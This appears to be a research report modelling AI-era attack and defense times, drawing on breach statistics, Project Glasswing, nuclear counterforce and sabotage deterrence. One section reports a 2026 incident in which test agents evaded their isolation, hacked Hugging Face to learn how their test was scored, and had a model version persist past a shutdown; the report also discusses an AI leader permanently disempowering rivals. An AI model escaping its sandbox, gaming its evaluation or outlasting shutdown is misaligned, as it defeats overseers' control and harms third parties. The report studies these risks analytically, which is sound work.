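In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender with enough resources can fix every flaw, because the number of flaws is limited. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker who adapts. If the defender gets good at detecting intrusions, the attacker works on avoiding detection. Investment in the attacker's AI therefore makes attacks more powerful and also makes the defender's AI less effective, which is the "discount" of the title.

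Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and find flaws first, but Bono thinks this would only reduce the discount, not eliminate it. Attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders have to fix the flaws without interrupting service or breaking other software. The 30 days of fixing in the table above are the same kind of delay.

Bono compares the two sides with an "arms race ratio". It is the increase in the probability of a breach from a little more attacking AI, divided by the decrease from a little more defensive AI. Above 1, extra investment does more for the attacker, and below 1 it does more for the defender. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

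R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀ · s · (1 + γ(N − 1))].

The six quantities are:

- α: how much the attacker gains from its first bit of AI.
- N: the number of attack surfaces, which are the separate places where an attacker might get in, such as email or cloud accounts.
- δ₀: how effective the defender's AI is before the attacker adapts.
- s: the breadth of the signals that the defender can use to detect attacks.
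- ρ: how thinly the capacity to process signals is spread as surfaces are added, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a fixed capacity divided among them).
- γ: how much a signal from one surface helps to detect attacks on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a signal from the surface under attack).

Bono's main result concerns γ. Suppose that the ratio is 0.5 with a single surface, so defense has the advantage, and that ρ is 1. With 10 surfaces and no correlation between signals, the ratio rises to 5, and with 100 surfaces to 50. With full correlation, it stays at 0.5 however many surfaces there are. Partial correlation helps a great deal too: at γ = 0.5, the ratio is about 0.91 with 10 surfaces and 0.99 with 100. (The inputs are invented for illustration, and Bono derives the formula without estimating the six quantities from data.)

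Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss overlap between what the attacker finds and what the defender finds, whereas Bono's correlation is between different parts of the defender's own monitoring. Both help the defender, but if an attacker gets in through a compromised supplier, correlated signals don't stop the initial compromise and can only help detect what the attacker does next. Good correlation may also lead attackers to use simpler methods that leave fewer traces. Bono expects attackers with a lot at stake to simplify their attacks instead of giving up, although simple attacks may not be enough to disempower a rival permanently.

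Once both sides are investing, the defender's own spending raises the ratio, because there is more defense for the attacker to undermine. A defender that starts with the advantage can therefore lose it as it invests more. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the opposite at high levels of investment, but their result concerns how many usable flaws the attacker has, while the first concerns the effect of the next unit of investment. The results also reflect a disagreement about whether a defender can ever finish its task. If attackers can keep adapting, no defense is complete, and DT in the Lag-Attack-Defense model has no clear end point.

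Like the older measures, the arms race ratio contains no durations, and timing matters less in Bono's model than in a race. If the contest has only one equilibrium and certain other conditions hold, each side's investment settles at the same level whether the defender starts early or late. A late start harms the defender only through extra losses from breaches in the meantime. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, by contrast, a single successful attack during that period would permanently disempower the laggard, and the contest would never reach equilibrium.

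## What do cybersecurity data say about attack and defense times?

Theories of offense and defense rarely include durations, but the security industry collects them, and its figures look very bad for defenders. Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, tracks how soon attackers first use a software flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The telecoms company Verizon tracks how long organisations take to fix flaws in its yearly report on data breaches. The median rose from 32 days to 43 in the 2026 report, according to CyberScoop.

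The two companies start and stop measuring at different events, and neither starts when an attacker begins work. Their figures are therefore not an attack time and a defense time. If they were, the offense-favouring condition (DT > AT) would hold easily.

### What each company measures

| | Mandiant's time-to-exploit | Verizon's time to patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | when the vendor releases a patch | when an organisation detects the flaw on its machines |
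| Clock stops | at the first known attack on anyone | when that organisation has fully patched the flaw |
| Flaws included | flaws that attackers have used | flaws in a US government catalog of those that attackers have used |
| Type of average | mean | median |
| Latest figure | −7 days (estimate for 2025) | 43 days |

Time-to-exploit is negative for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor releases a patch. If a group spends a year finding a flaw and preparing to use it, then strikes a week before the patch, its time-to-exploit is −7 days even though its attack took a year. The negative number means only that the attackers finished before the vendor, which may have started much later, perhaps because somebody noticed the attack.

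Few data exist on how long attackers take to develop exploits. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 privately held exploits, Ablon and Bogart found that turning a known flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a finding that a zero-day stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 days after someone detects the attack. The samples are very different, but they suggest that vendors are not slower than attackers once both know about a flaw. Defenders fall behind because they usually learn about the flaw later, and because a patch protects users only after they install it.

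Mandiant's figure is also a mean, so a few late attacks can change it a lot. In 2018 and 2019 the mean was about two months, even though Mandiant found that most exploitation came before the patch or within a few days of it. The mean then fell to 44 days in 2020 and early 2021 and to 32 days for 2021 and 2022, according to Duo's *attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. For flaws disclosed in 2023, Mandiant reported a mean of 5 days. That figure excludes 15 unusually late cases, which would have raised it to 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, a translated summary of Mandiant's report. So the fall from 63 days to −7 doesn't mean that a typical attack now comes 70 days sooner.

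Some of the fall may reflect a change in the mix of flaws. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in the 2023 sample were zero-days. That is 70 percent, up from 62 percent in the two previous years. CPO Magazine suggests that better detection may be revealing attacks that would previously have been missed, although Mandiant also had evidence that attackers were deliberately moving faster.

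### The flaws that nobody attacks

Mandiant's average time-to-exploit has a selection effect because it includes only flaws that somebody has seen attacked, which leaves out most flaws. Mosk's data cover about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited about 1.6 percent of them by late October 2026 (a total over his four groups of firms). Even among flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit or demonstration, 72 percent had no known attacks, according to Help Net Security.

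The results also depend on the catalog. Of the exploited flaws in Mosk's data, only about 43 percent were already under attack on the day of publication. The median gap between publication and the first evidence of an attack was zero days for the large American technology firms he studies, 17 days for the thousands of smaller and miscellaneous vendors, and 175 days for Chinese firms. Mosk attributes the long Chinese gap partly to slower detection, so the gap reflects how quickly attacks are detected as well as how quickly they occur.

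The selection effect matters more for some questions than for others. Time-to-exploit is almost no evidence about typical flaws, because attackers never use them. But an attacker in a race needs a flaw that works, and the flaws that attackers have chosen are better evidence about that. The time of the first attack on anyone is still a poor guide to the risk for one particular rival, because attackers might hit a thousand other companies first or have no reason to attack that rival at all.

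### Why patching takes weeks

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of fixes for the same research, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure, compared with Verizon's 43 days. The 9-day figure counts single instances, meaning one flaw on one machine, whereas Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has fixed it everywhere.

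An organisation can take much longer to fix all its machines than to fix a typical one. Suppose each machine's fix independently takes an exponentially distributed time with a median of 9 days. The median time until an organisation has fixed the last of 20 machines is then about 44 days. The 20 machines are hypothetical, so the closeness to Verizon's figure is a coincidence. An attacker who can choose among the machines cares about when the last one is fixed, at least if it leads to something valuable.

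Some machines stay open to attack much longer than this calculation implies. Abbasi reports that 35 percent of instances were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the government catalog, up from 27 percent a year earlier, and that about 9 percent had no near-term prospect of a fix. Across the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study, 26 percent of the catalogued flaws were completely fixed, down from 38 percent.

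The main cause seems to be the volume of instances, which rose in Qualys's records from 69 million to 527 million in four years, while the median time to close one stayed at 9 days. Even the best organisations fix only 30 to 40 percent of instances in the first week, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, and Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, thinks that patching has reached its "speed of light". Abbasi concludes that organisations need automated repair. Qualys sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but slow patching also appears in Verizon's own figures.

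AI explains little of this so far. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Kutscher writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The attack and defense times therefore mostly describe contests between people, and a modeller has to guess how AI changes each step.

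*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a pessimistic guess about "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. These organisations may have sensibly neglected security because attacking them wasn't worth the effort. AI reduces the effort each attack takes, so more attackers will bother. It also lets attackers develop exploits sooner, so these organisations would be too slow even if they caught up with today's best defenders. In a race model, the increase in attackers matters less because the leader already has a strong reason to attack, but the faster development of exploits applies directly to DT.

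Besides patching, an organisation can disconnect a vulnerable machine, limit what an intruder can reach from it, or detect and remove the intruder. Organisations that detected intrusions themselves in 2025 still took about nine days to do so, according to Help Net Security. Where one criminal group passed its access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations, but the drop suggests how little time a defender may have when attackers automate a step.

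### Project Glasswing, where defenders went first

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and write exploits for them with little human help. The program, Project Glasswing, let them use the model to defend their own software and open-source software. Mosk treats the program as a natural experiment on what happens when defenders get a better tool before attackers do.

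He compares 13 organisations, the twelve launch partners and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms that make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. None of the Chinese firms could join because Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. They could still use Chinese AI models that were weaker at this work, so the comparison measures what Mythos Preview adds to other AI tools rather than what AI adds to human work.

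Mosk uses a method called difference-in-differences. He measures how the number of flaws each firm disclosed changed after it got access, then subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. This isolates the effect of access if disclosures in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. That assumption cannot be proved, but Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups from three to six months before access, and he found no effect when he repeated the analysis with an imaginary launch one year earlier.

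From October 2025 to September 2026, access increased disclosures by an estimated 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their previous number. Security teams at the firms with access found about 4 of the published flaws per firm per month before access and 32 afterwards.

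Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, so Mosk also used 26 large firms from elsewhere as a comparison. Against these firms, the increase was only about 40 percent, which is borderline statistically significant. This comparison ends in May 2026 because some of the firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the program in June. Increases relative to the Chinese firms were also smaller in the first two months, at about 27 and 68 percent, so the two results are compatible.

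Finding more flaws did not slow vendors' fixes for the flaws they disclosed. Mosk checked this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. But the vendors were already slow before they had access, fixing only 28 percent of these flaws within 90 days and taking roughly 110 days to fix the typical flaw (converted from Mosk's logarithmic average). Few of these cases were emergencies, and researchers often give vendors 90 days, so the figure reflects ordinary practice rather than the fastest possible speed.

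The delay could also grow. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The two figures cover slightly different sets of flaws, but they suggest that AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

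### Did the head start stop any attacks?

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, flaws already under attack when published, fell by about 70 percent. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, the zero-day share fell by about 60 percent, but the fall in attacks within a month was no longer statistically significant.

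The number of exploited flaws, however, did not change significantly relative to those 26 firms. Both before and after the launch, attackers used about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed Glasswing flaws within three months. The shares fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using, which Mosk calls dilution. For example, if a firm used to disclose 29 flaws a month and attackers used 1.4 percent of them, adding 36 flaws that nobody attacks lowers the share by 0.8 points, to about 0.6 percent, without preventing any attacks.

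Mosk reads the decline in the shares as "suggestive rather than established". The counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks. His Chinese comparison included only eight flaws that attackers used within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Attackers had probably also developed most of the zero-days of April to September 2026 before the launch, so any benefit would appear later.

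Whether finding more flaws hurts attackers depends on whether defenders find the same flaws that attackers have. Older estimates of this overlap are low. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a private stockpile of zero-days within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of flaws and estimated that someone else finds 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year of their first discovery.

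Both estimates describe human searchers, and AI tools may find the same flaws more often. But the estimates help explain why six months of Glasswing data can't settle the question. At a rate of 20 percent a year, defenders have about a 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw within six months. The Glasswing firms see about four zero-days a month, so doubling that chance would prevent less than one of those four, a change too small to detect in Mosk's data.

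In the race model, early access for defenders acts as a head start. If both sides would otherwise start together and the defender gets the tool H days earlier, the attack succeeds only if

AT < DT − H.

Suppose an attack takes 10 days and a defense takes 43. If both start at the same time, the attacker finishes 33 days earlier, but a head start (H) of 33 days or more lets the defender finish in time. A modeller who ignored H and saw few successful attacks might wrongly conclude that defense is faster than attack.

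In a race between AIs, the lag would normally give the attacker a head start. Glasswing gave defenders the head start instead, because Anthropic had the more capable model and chose to give it to them. A laggard could expect the same help only if someone with access to comparable technology wanted to protect it.

A vendor's patch also doesn't protect users until they install it, and Mosk doesn't observe whether or when they did. If installation takes weeks, much of the head start could be gone before users are any safer.

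### Contests with a common start

Comparing AT with DT directly would require starting an attacker and a defender at the same moment on the same system. Contests between AI systems come closer to this than records of real breaches do, but they omit much of what makes defense slow.

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real open-source code for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They faced no attackers, and no organisation had to test the patches or install them on its machines. The result shows that writing a patch can be very quick, which makes installation a larger share of the remaining delay.

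*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, each with one attacker and one defender. In each 15-minute match, both teams had to protect identical vulnerable machines while attacking each other's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, so neither side had the better AI.

Whether defenders did better than attackers depends on the definition of a successful defense. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of the 46 team performances, while attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3 percent, a statistically significant difference. But some defenders broke their own services while patching. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9 percent when success also required uninterrupted service, and to 15.2 percent when it further required that no attacker got in. Neither rate differed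 significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

Balassone and colleagues describe this as near parity, but the sample is too small to show that the two sides are equal. Under the strictest definition, the difference between attack and defense could plausibly range from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 points in the attackers'. The two sides also started with unequal access, since defenders had full control of their machines while attackers knew only their target's address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software.

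The strictest rate also understates how often defenders kept attackers out. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, but most of the other 33 don't count as complete defenses because the defender had patched nothing or had interrupted a service. Unlike in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, both sides often failed in these matches. The researchers think the 15-minute limit cut off many multi-stage attacks, so longer matches could favour attackers. They recommend measuring how long each side takes, which a race model needs.

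Newer AI models are much better at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network, where a full takeover required 32 steps. Mosk reports that the model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the test is a poor guide to real companies, but the race model also defines attack time as the time needed against an undefended rival. The reported scores count steps rather than time, so they show that the attack is possible but not how long it takes.

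### A range for the offense-favouring condition

None of these studies measures how often DT exceeds AT, so the probability ranges below are this report's own estimates, based on judgement. They assume that attacker and defender have equally capable AI and start at the same moment. The attacker wants to gain control of an important system, and the defender wants to block every practical route to it by patching, disconnecting or monitoring machines.

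For ordinary defenders, a reasonable probability range is .80 to .95. These organisations need about six weeks to patch a flaw fully, and many leave some machines unpatched for much longer. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine. AI can write the patches, but it cannot quickly replace old software or give an organisation permission to interrupt its services. The probability should be below 1 because some organisations can disconnect their important systems within hours and some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to patches.

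For well-resourced defenders, meaning organisations that control their own software, have AI as good as the attacker's and can install fixes without waiting for anyone else, .40 to .75 seems reasonable. The best evidence in their favour is the 45-minute patches in DARPA's contest and the many failed attacks in the matches that Balassone and colleagues ran. However, different searchers tend to find different flaws, which suggests that defenders will often miss the one an attacker finds. The Glasswing firms were also slow to fix flaws, even though they are among the richest software companies in the world. A value somewhat above one half fits this evidence best, but it could easily be too high or too low.

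If attack and defense times are exponentially distributed, each probability corresponds to a ratio of average times. The range for ordinary defenders means that defense takes between 4 and 19 times as long as attack on average. For well-resourced defenders, it takes between two thirds as long and three times as long. A laggard that is a frontier AI or its developer would presumably be closer to the well-resourced group, unless its survival depended on suppliers or infrastructure operators that patch as slowly as ordinary defenders.

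## Does breaching software resemble removing a rival for good?

The ranges for ordinary and well-resourced defenders describe an attacker who wants control of an important computer system. But in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader's attack has to disempower its rival permanently. Most organisations that suffer a breach find it, repair the damage and carry on, so attack times from cybersecurity are probably too short for the model. The size of the error depends on the rival, since a nuclear-armed state is a very different target from a company.

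### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the AI agents in the test off the internet and away from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, to look for clues about how OpenAI scored the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents gained access to the internet on 8 July. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. On 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets, and later that day they ran their first commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrative and host-level access across several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's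 services. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

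Hugging Face survived the breach. It had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials by the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or the software it distributes. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests, according to a passage reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* by the security expert Schneier (2026). Hugging Face apologised for any disruption but reported no shutdown.

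If breaking in counted as the attack and expelling the intruders as the defense, this case would meet the offense-favouring condition. The agents had administrative access by 12 July, and Hugging Face did not remove them until the next day. In the model, the leader would have won at that point, but Hugging Face was still operating.

It is less clear what would have happened if the agents had tried to destroy Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scoring. They were able to modify the company's computing infrastructure, so they could probably have done far more damage. Many of them also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why, so Hugging Face did not face the full attack. The case is good evidence that AI agents can get deep into a company within days, but it provides little evidence about whether a company can survive a deliberate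 attempt to destroy it.

### Recovery, copies and physical assets

A company can restore deleted files from backups unless the attacker has destroyed those too. An AI developer's most valuable files are its models' weights, the numbers that training produces. If the developer keeps a copy of the weights on a disconnected disk, no attack over a network can reach that copy. To remove the developer for good, the leader would have to destroy or seize every copy and stop the people who know how to train another model from doing so.

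Finding every copy is hard even for the owner. After the attack, OpenAI set out to shut down the family of internal models that was mainly responsible. Staff reported that all the family's workloads had been shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI could search its own systems freely, whereas a leader would have to search a rival's systems while the rival tried to hide the copies. A rival that is itself an AI might also copy itself to machines that nobody associates with it.

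Repairs may not last, however. On 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents controlled an internal server that supplies software packages. It took the server offline and blocked the known ways in. By 8 July, agents were using a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through the same kind of server. An attacker who always finds another way in could keep a rival's systems out of use without destroying them. But this would work only while the attacks continued, and the rival could use any pause to rebuild on isolated machines.

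Chips, data centres and power stations are harder to destroy through software than files are. Stuxnet, for example, delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that severe cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving a state with leading cyber capabilities. AI could change this, but a leader that wanted to destroy a rival's factories and laboratories would probably need physical weapons, which take time to build.

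### More than one defender

The leader may also have several rivals. Suppose there are three, and removing each takes an exponentially distributed time averaging 100 days. If the leader attacks all three at once, it removes the last one after about 183 days on average, or 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3). If it attacks them one after another, it needs 300 days on average, and the later rivals have plenty of warning.

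Defenders can also help one another. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials its agents had collected, and the two companies found they were investigating the same intrusion. States have formal alliances for this purpose. An attack on the United States would commit Britain and France, which have their own nuclear weapons, to respond, although nobody can be sure they would.

### Defenses that exist before the race

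A nuclear-armed state built its main defense decades ago, so it does not fit the model's assumption that a laggard starts building its defense only once it is capable. Such a state can deter a leader even if it cannot block an attack, as long as enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate.

This means the leader must use its attack time (AT) to invent, build and deploy something that makes the old defense useless. The model can still count the time needed to neutralise the weapons as part of AT, but then an attack could take years.

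Retaliation requires knowing who attacked. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know which model had driven the attack, and OpenAI first connected its own agents to it on 20 July. A leader might therefore be able to conceal its role in a cyberattack for a while, but this would be much harder if the attack were large enough to disarm a nuclear state.

### Why nuclear forces are hard to eliminate

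Ballistic-missile submarines are the main obstacle, because an attacker usually doesn't know where they are. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that a state can also disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, so even an early superintelligence might be unable to disable them by hacking. He also considers tiny drones that jam launch mechanisms, but expects the drones to miss some. Dozens of warheads might remain. For example, an attack that disabled 97 percent of a state's 1,000 warheads would leave 30.

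Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give broader reasons to doubt that AI will quickly bring a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. The leader may need to be far ahead. In their example, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, even if a state at level 16 couldn't. They also cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends on having many important weapons. Robotics is advancing relatively slowly, so better AI may not quickly produce those weapons.

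Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a rival can stop the gap from growing by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. They add that if AI improves itself very quickly, the state that built it may lose control of it, leaving no state with the advantage. This last argument does not help a laggard in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's setting, where the leader is the AI itself and doesn't need anyone else to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim that any of their arguments is conclusive. They make a good case that a decisive advantage would not arrive automatically with the first very capable AI, but they do not estimate how long an attack would take.

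### How AI could shorten the attack

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI could make it practical to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. The most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime. Silos are in known places, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison, and most submarines are in port. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast or weapons from orbit could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response.

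That leaves a few submarines at sea and any missiles that escape the first strike. The attacker would have to find the submarines and shoot down any missiles its rival still launched. American missile defense is far too small for this, with 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. If the hits are independent, stopping one missile with 99.9 percent probability takes nine interceptors, so 44 are enough for only four missiles.

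Pimpale therefore imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground, about 100,000 in space, and surveillance satellites. The technology is known, but deploying it now would be far too expensive or slow. AI would have to automate most of the research, engineering and preparation for mass production, and cut the cost of each unit by orders of magnitude. The attacker would also need a large defense budget and access to advanced chips. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt it, and sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038.

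Even then, going from a sufficient AI lead to a usable first-strike capability would take an estimated two to five years. Launching 100,000 interceptors would mean sending up about 55 a day for five years, or about 137 a day for two, with no time set aside to design them. Faster thinking would help with the design, but the program would still have to wait for experiments, factories and launches. The analysis assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work, not necessarily superintelligence, so a more capable AI might find a quicker method that nobody has thought of.

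If the rival noticed the leader's preparations, it would respond, perhaps by digging tunnels, building decoys, expanding its arsenal or keeping more submarines at sea. Pimpale expects the leader's better AI to overcome such countermeasures faster than the rival can produce them. The leader might also hide its preparations, for instance by presenting orbital weapons as data centres, but a single successful spy could expose them.

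A history of near misses supports Pimpale's view that the survival of nuclear forces is not guaranteed. In 1983, a secret American study found that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions, and the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. So the balance can shift even without AI. But the United States never tested that advantage, and a favorable result under generous assumptions is a poor reason to risk losing a city.

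Two to five years seems a reasonable central estimate for a leader whose AI is strong but not overwhelmingly superhuman. It could easily take longer, since every part of the scheme has to work and the analysis leaves out politics. It would take less time only if the leader found a way around the industrial bottleneck.

### When the laggard strikes first

In the basic model, the laggard can only defend itself. But a state doesn't need advanced AI to cut a data centre's cables or bomb its power supply, so a lagging state can attack before either side finishes its takeoff.

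Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose basing deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert operations or cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Because each state expects this, none should try. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, but that keeping it stable would require clear steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and some transparency about what those centres do.

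The effect on the race is easy to add to the model. Let B be the delay that sabotage causes before the leader becomes capable. The leader's attack then lands at TT + B + AT, and it succeeds only if

AT + B < LT + DT.

In the example with a 10-day attack, a 6-day defense and a 6-day lag, the leader won by two days, so delaying the leader by more than two days would save the laggard. If the delay were longer than the six-day lag, the laggard would become capable first and take over as leader.

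The laggard's sabotage is much easier than the leader's attack, because it only has to delay the leader, while the leader's attack has to keep the laggard from ever recovering. Breaches that a victim can repair are therefore poor evidence that the leader would win, but they might be enough for the laggard.

The length of the takeoff cancels out of the basic model, but it matters here because a longer takeoff gives the laggard more time to notice the project and interfere. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects that a takeoff lasting months to years would leave China time to respond to an American project, though an unexpected jump in capabilities might not.

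### Would states really do it?

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the laggard:

- China expects a superintelligence that only the United States has to leave it almost powerless (about 70 percent).
- Given that expectation, China takes actions that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

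Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent for the whole argument. In the race model, however, a delay can save the laggard even if the leader refuses to back down. The relevant product is then .7 × .6 = .42 for a delay of at least six months. (Delaney reports the first figure but not the second.)

Delaney collects several objections to each claim. China might doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, or trust its nuclear weapons to protect it anyway. It might also expect to catch up soon, or fear that an attack on American soil would escalate. No obvious event marks when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so the United States could expand its project gradually without giving China a clear reason to act. The United States might also keep going if it thought China was bluffing, or if it could move its chips underground and spread training over many sites.

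Most of these objections have replies. A threat can deter without an exact red line. Russia, for example, has to guess which incursions NATO would shoot down. China could begin with small acts of sabotage to show where its limits are. AI chips are also still concentrated in places that are fairly easy to damage, and hardening them would take time, during which the laggard could catch up. The 60 percent figures seem defensible, but they are one researcher's judgements and should not carry much weight in a calculation.

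Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage can hold a project back indefinitely. Better algorithms and chips don't depend on one large data centre, and eventually developers might advance without such centres at all. They also worry that if AI makes leading projects very resistant to hacking, a laggard could threaten them only with a missile strike, and a mistaken belief about what a data centre was doing could start a nuclear war. So sabotage may be most effective early in a race and become more dangerous later.

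The leader may also be the one that attacks early. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) study wars that states start to keep others from gaining power. They think such a war is unlikely, but find that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This weakens the case for assuming that the laggard would strike first. It does not show that leaders would try to remove their rivals permanently, since a leader can preserve a monopoly by repeatedly damaging the rival's AI program.

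### Two definitions of attack

A breach and a permanent victory are different enough to need separate definitions:

- A **disabling attack** puts a rival's important computer systems out of use, or takes them out of its control, for long enough that it temporarily cannot compete or defend itself.
- A **removal attack** leaves a rival state, developer or AI system permanently unable to compete or resist. Only this meets Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's definition.

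Hendrycks and colleagues make a related distinction for states. An AI weapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure but left its nuclear weapons usable could give the attacker "subnuclear dominance". A "strategic monopoly" would require overcoming the nuclear weapons as well.

The following time spans are unsourced judgements. They include planning time and assume that the leader's AI is at least as good as the best human specialists.

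| | Plausible attack time | Middle of the span on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling attack | 2 days to 6 months | about 19 days |
| Removal attack | 6 months to 10 years | about 2.2 years |

The low end of the range for disabling a rival is close to the time the agents took at Hugging Face, plus some time to do lasting damage. The high end allows for a rival that has isolated its most important systems, so that the attacker must find several new flaws, each of which may take weeks to exploit.

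For removing a rival, the lower end of the range fits a developer or AI system that depends on a few known sites and has no state willing to protect it. The upper part, from about two years, fits a nuclear-armed state, because the leader would have to overcome that state's existing weapons. A developer under such a state's protection may be almost as hard to remove as the state itself. Superintelligence could make even six months too long, but the evidence for that is mostly that it is hard to rule out.

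Repeated disabling attacks could lead to a rival's permanent removal. If a leader puts its rival's AI program out of action for three months, it adds three months to the rival's lag. By doing so each time the rival recovers, the leader might build up the years of lag that removal requires, provided that the rival doesn't retaliate or find a lasting defense first.

The earlier ranges for the offense-favouring condition apply only to disabling attacks. A nuclear-armed rival already has its main defense against removal, so DT is not greater than AT when the race begins. The leader can win only by making that defense obsolete, which the basic model does not allow.

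## How far behind were the followers in earlier technology races?

If the middles of the earlier ranges are about right, a disabling attack takes 19 days and a removal attack takes 2.2 years. The lag-favouring condition holds only if the laggard is behind by more time than the attack takes. Earlier technology races offer some evidence about the size of this lag, which has ranged from months to decades. The United States put its first satellite into orbit four months after the Soviet Union did. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, found that around 1900, competitors took almost 33 years on average to enter the market for a major new product.

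The second figure is about 100 times the first, so a modeller who wants a prior for the lag has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to base it on.

### Six races between two superpowers

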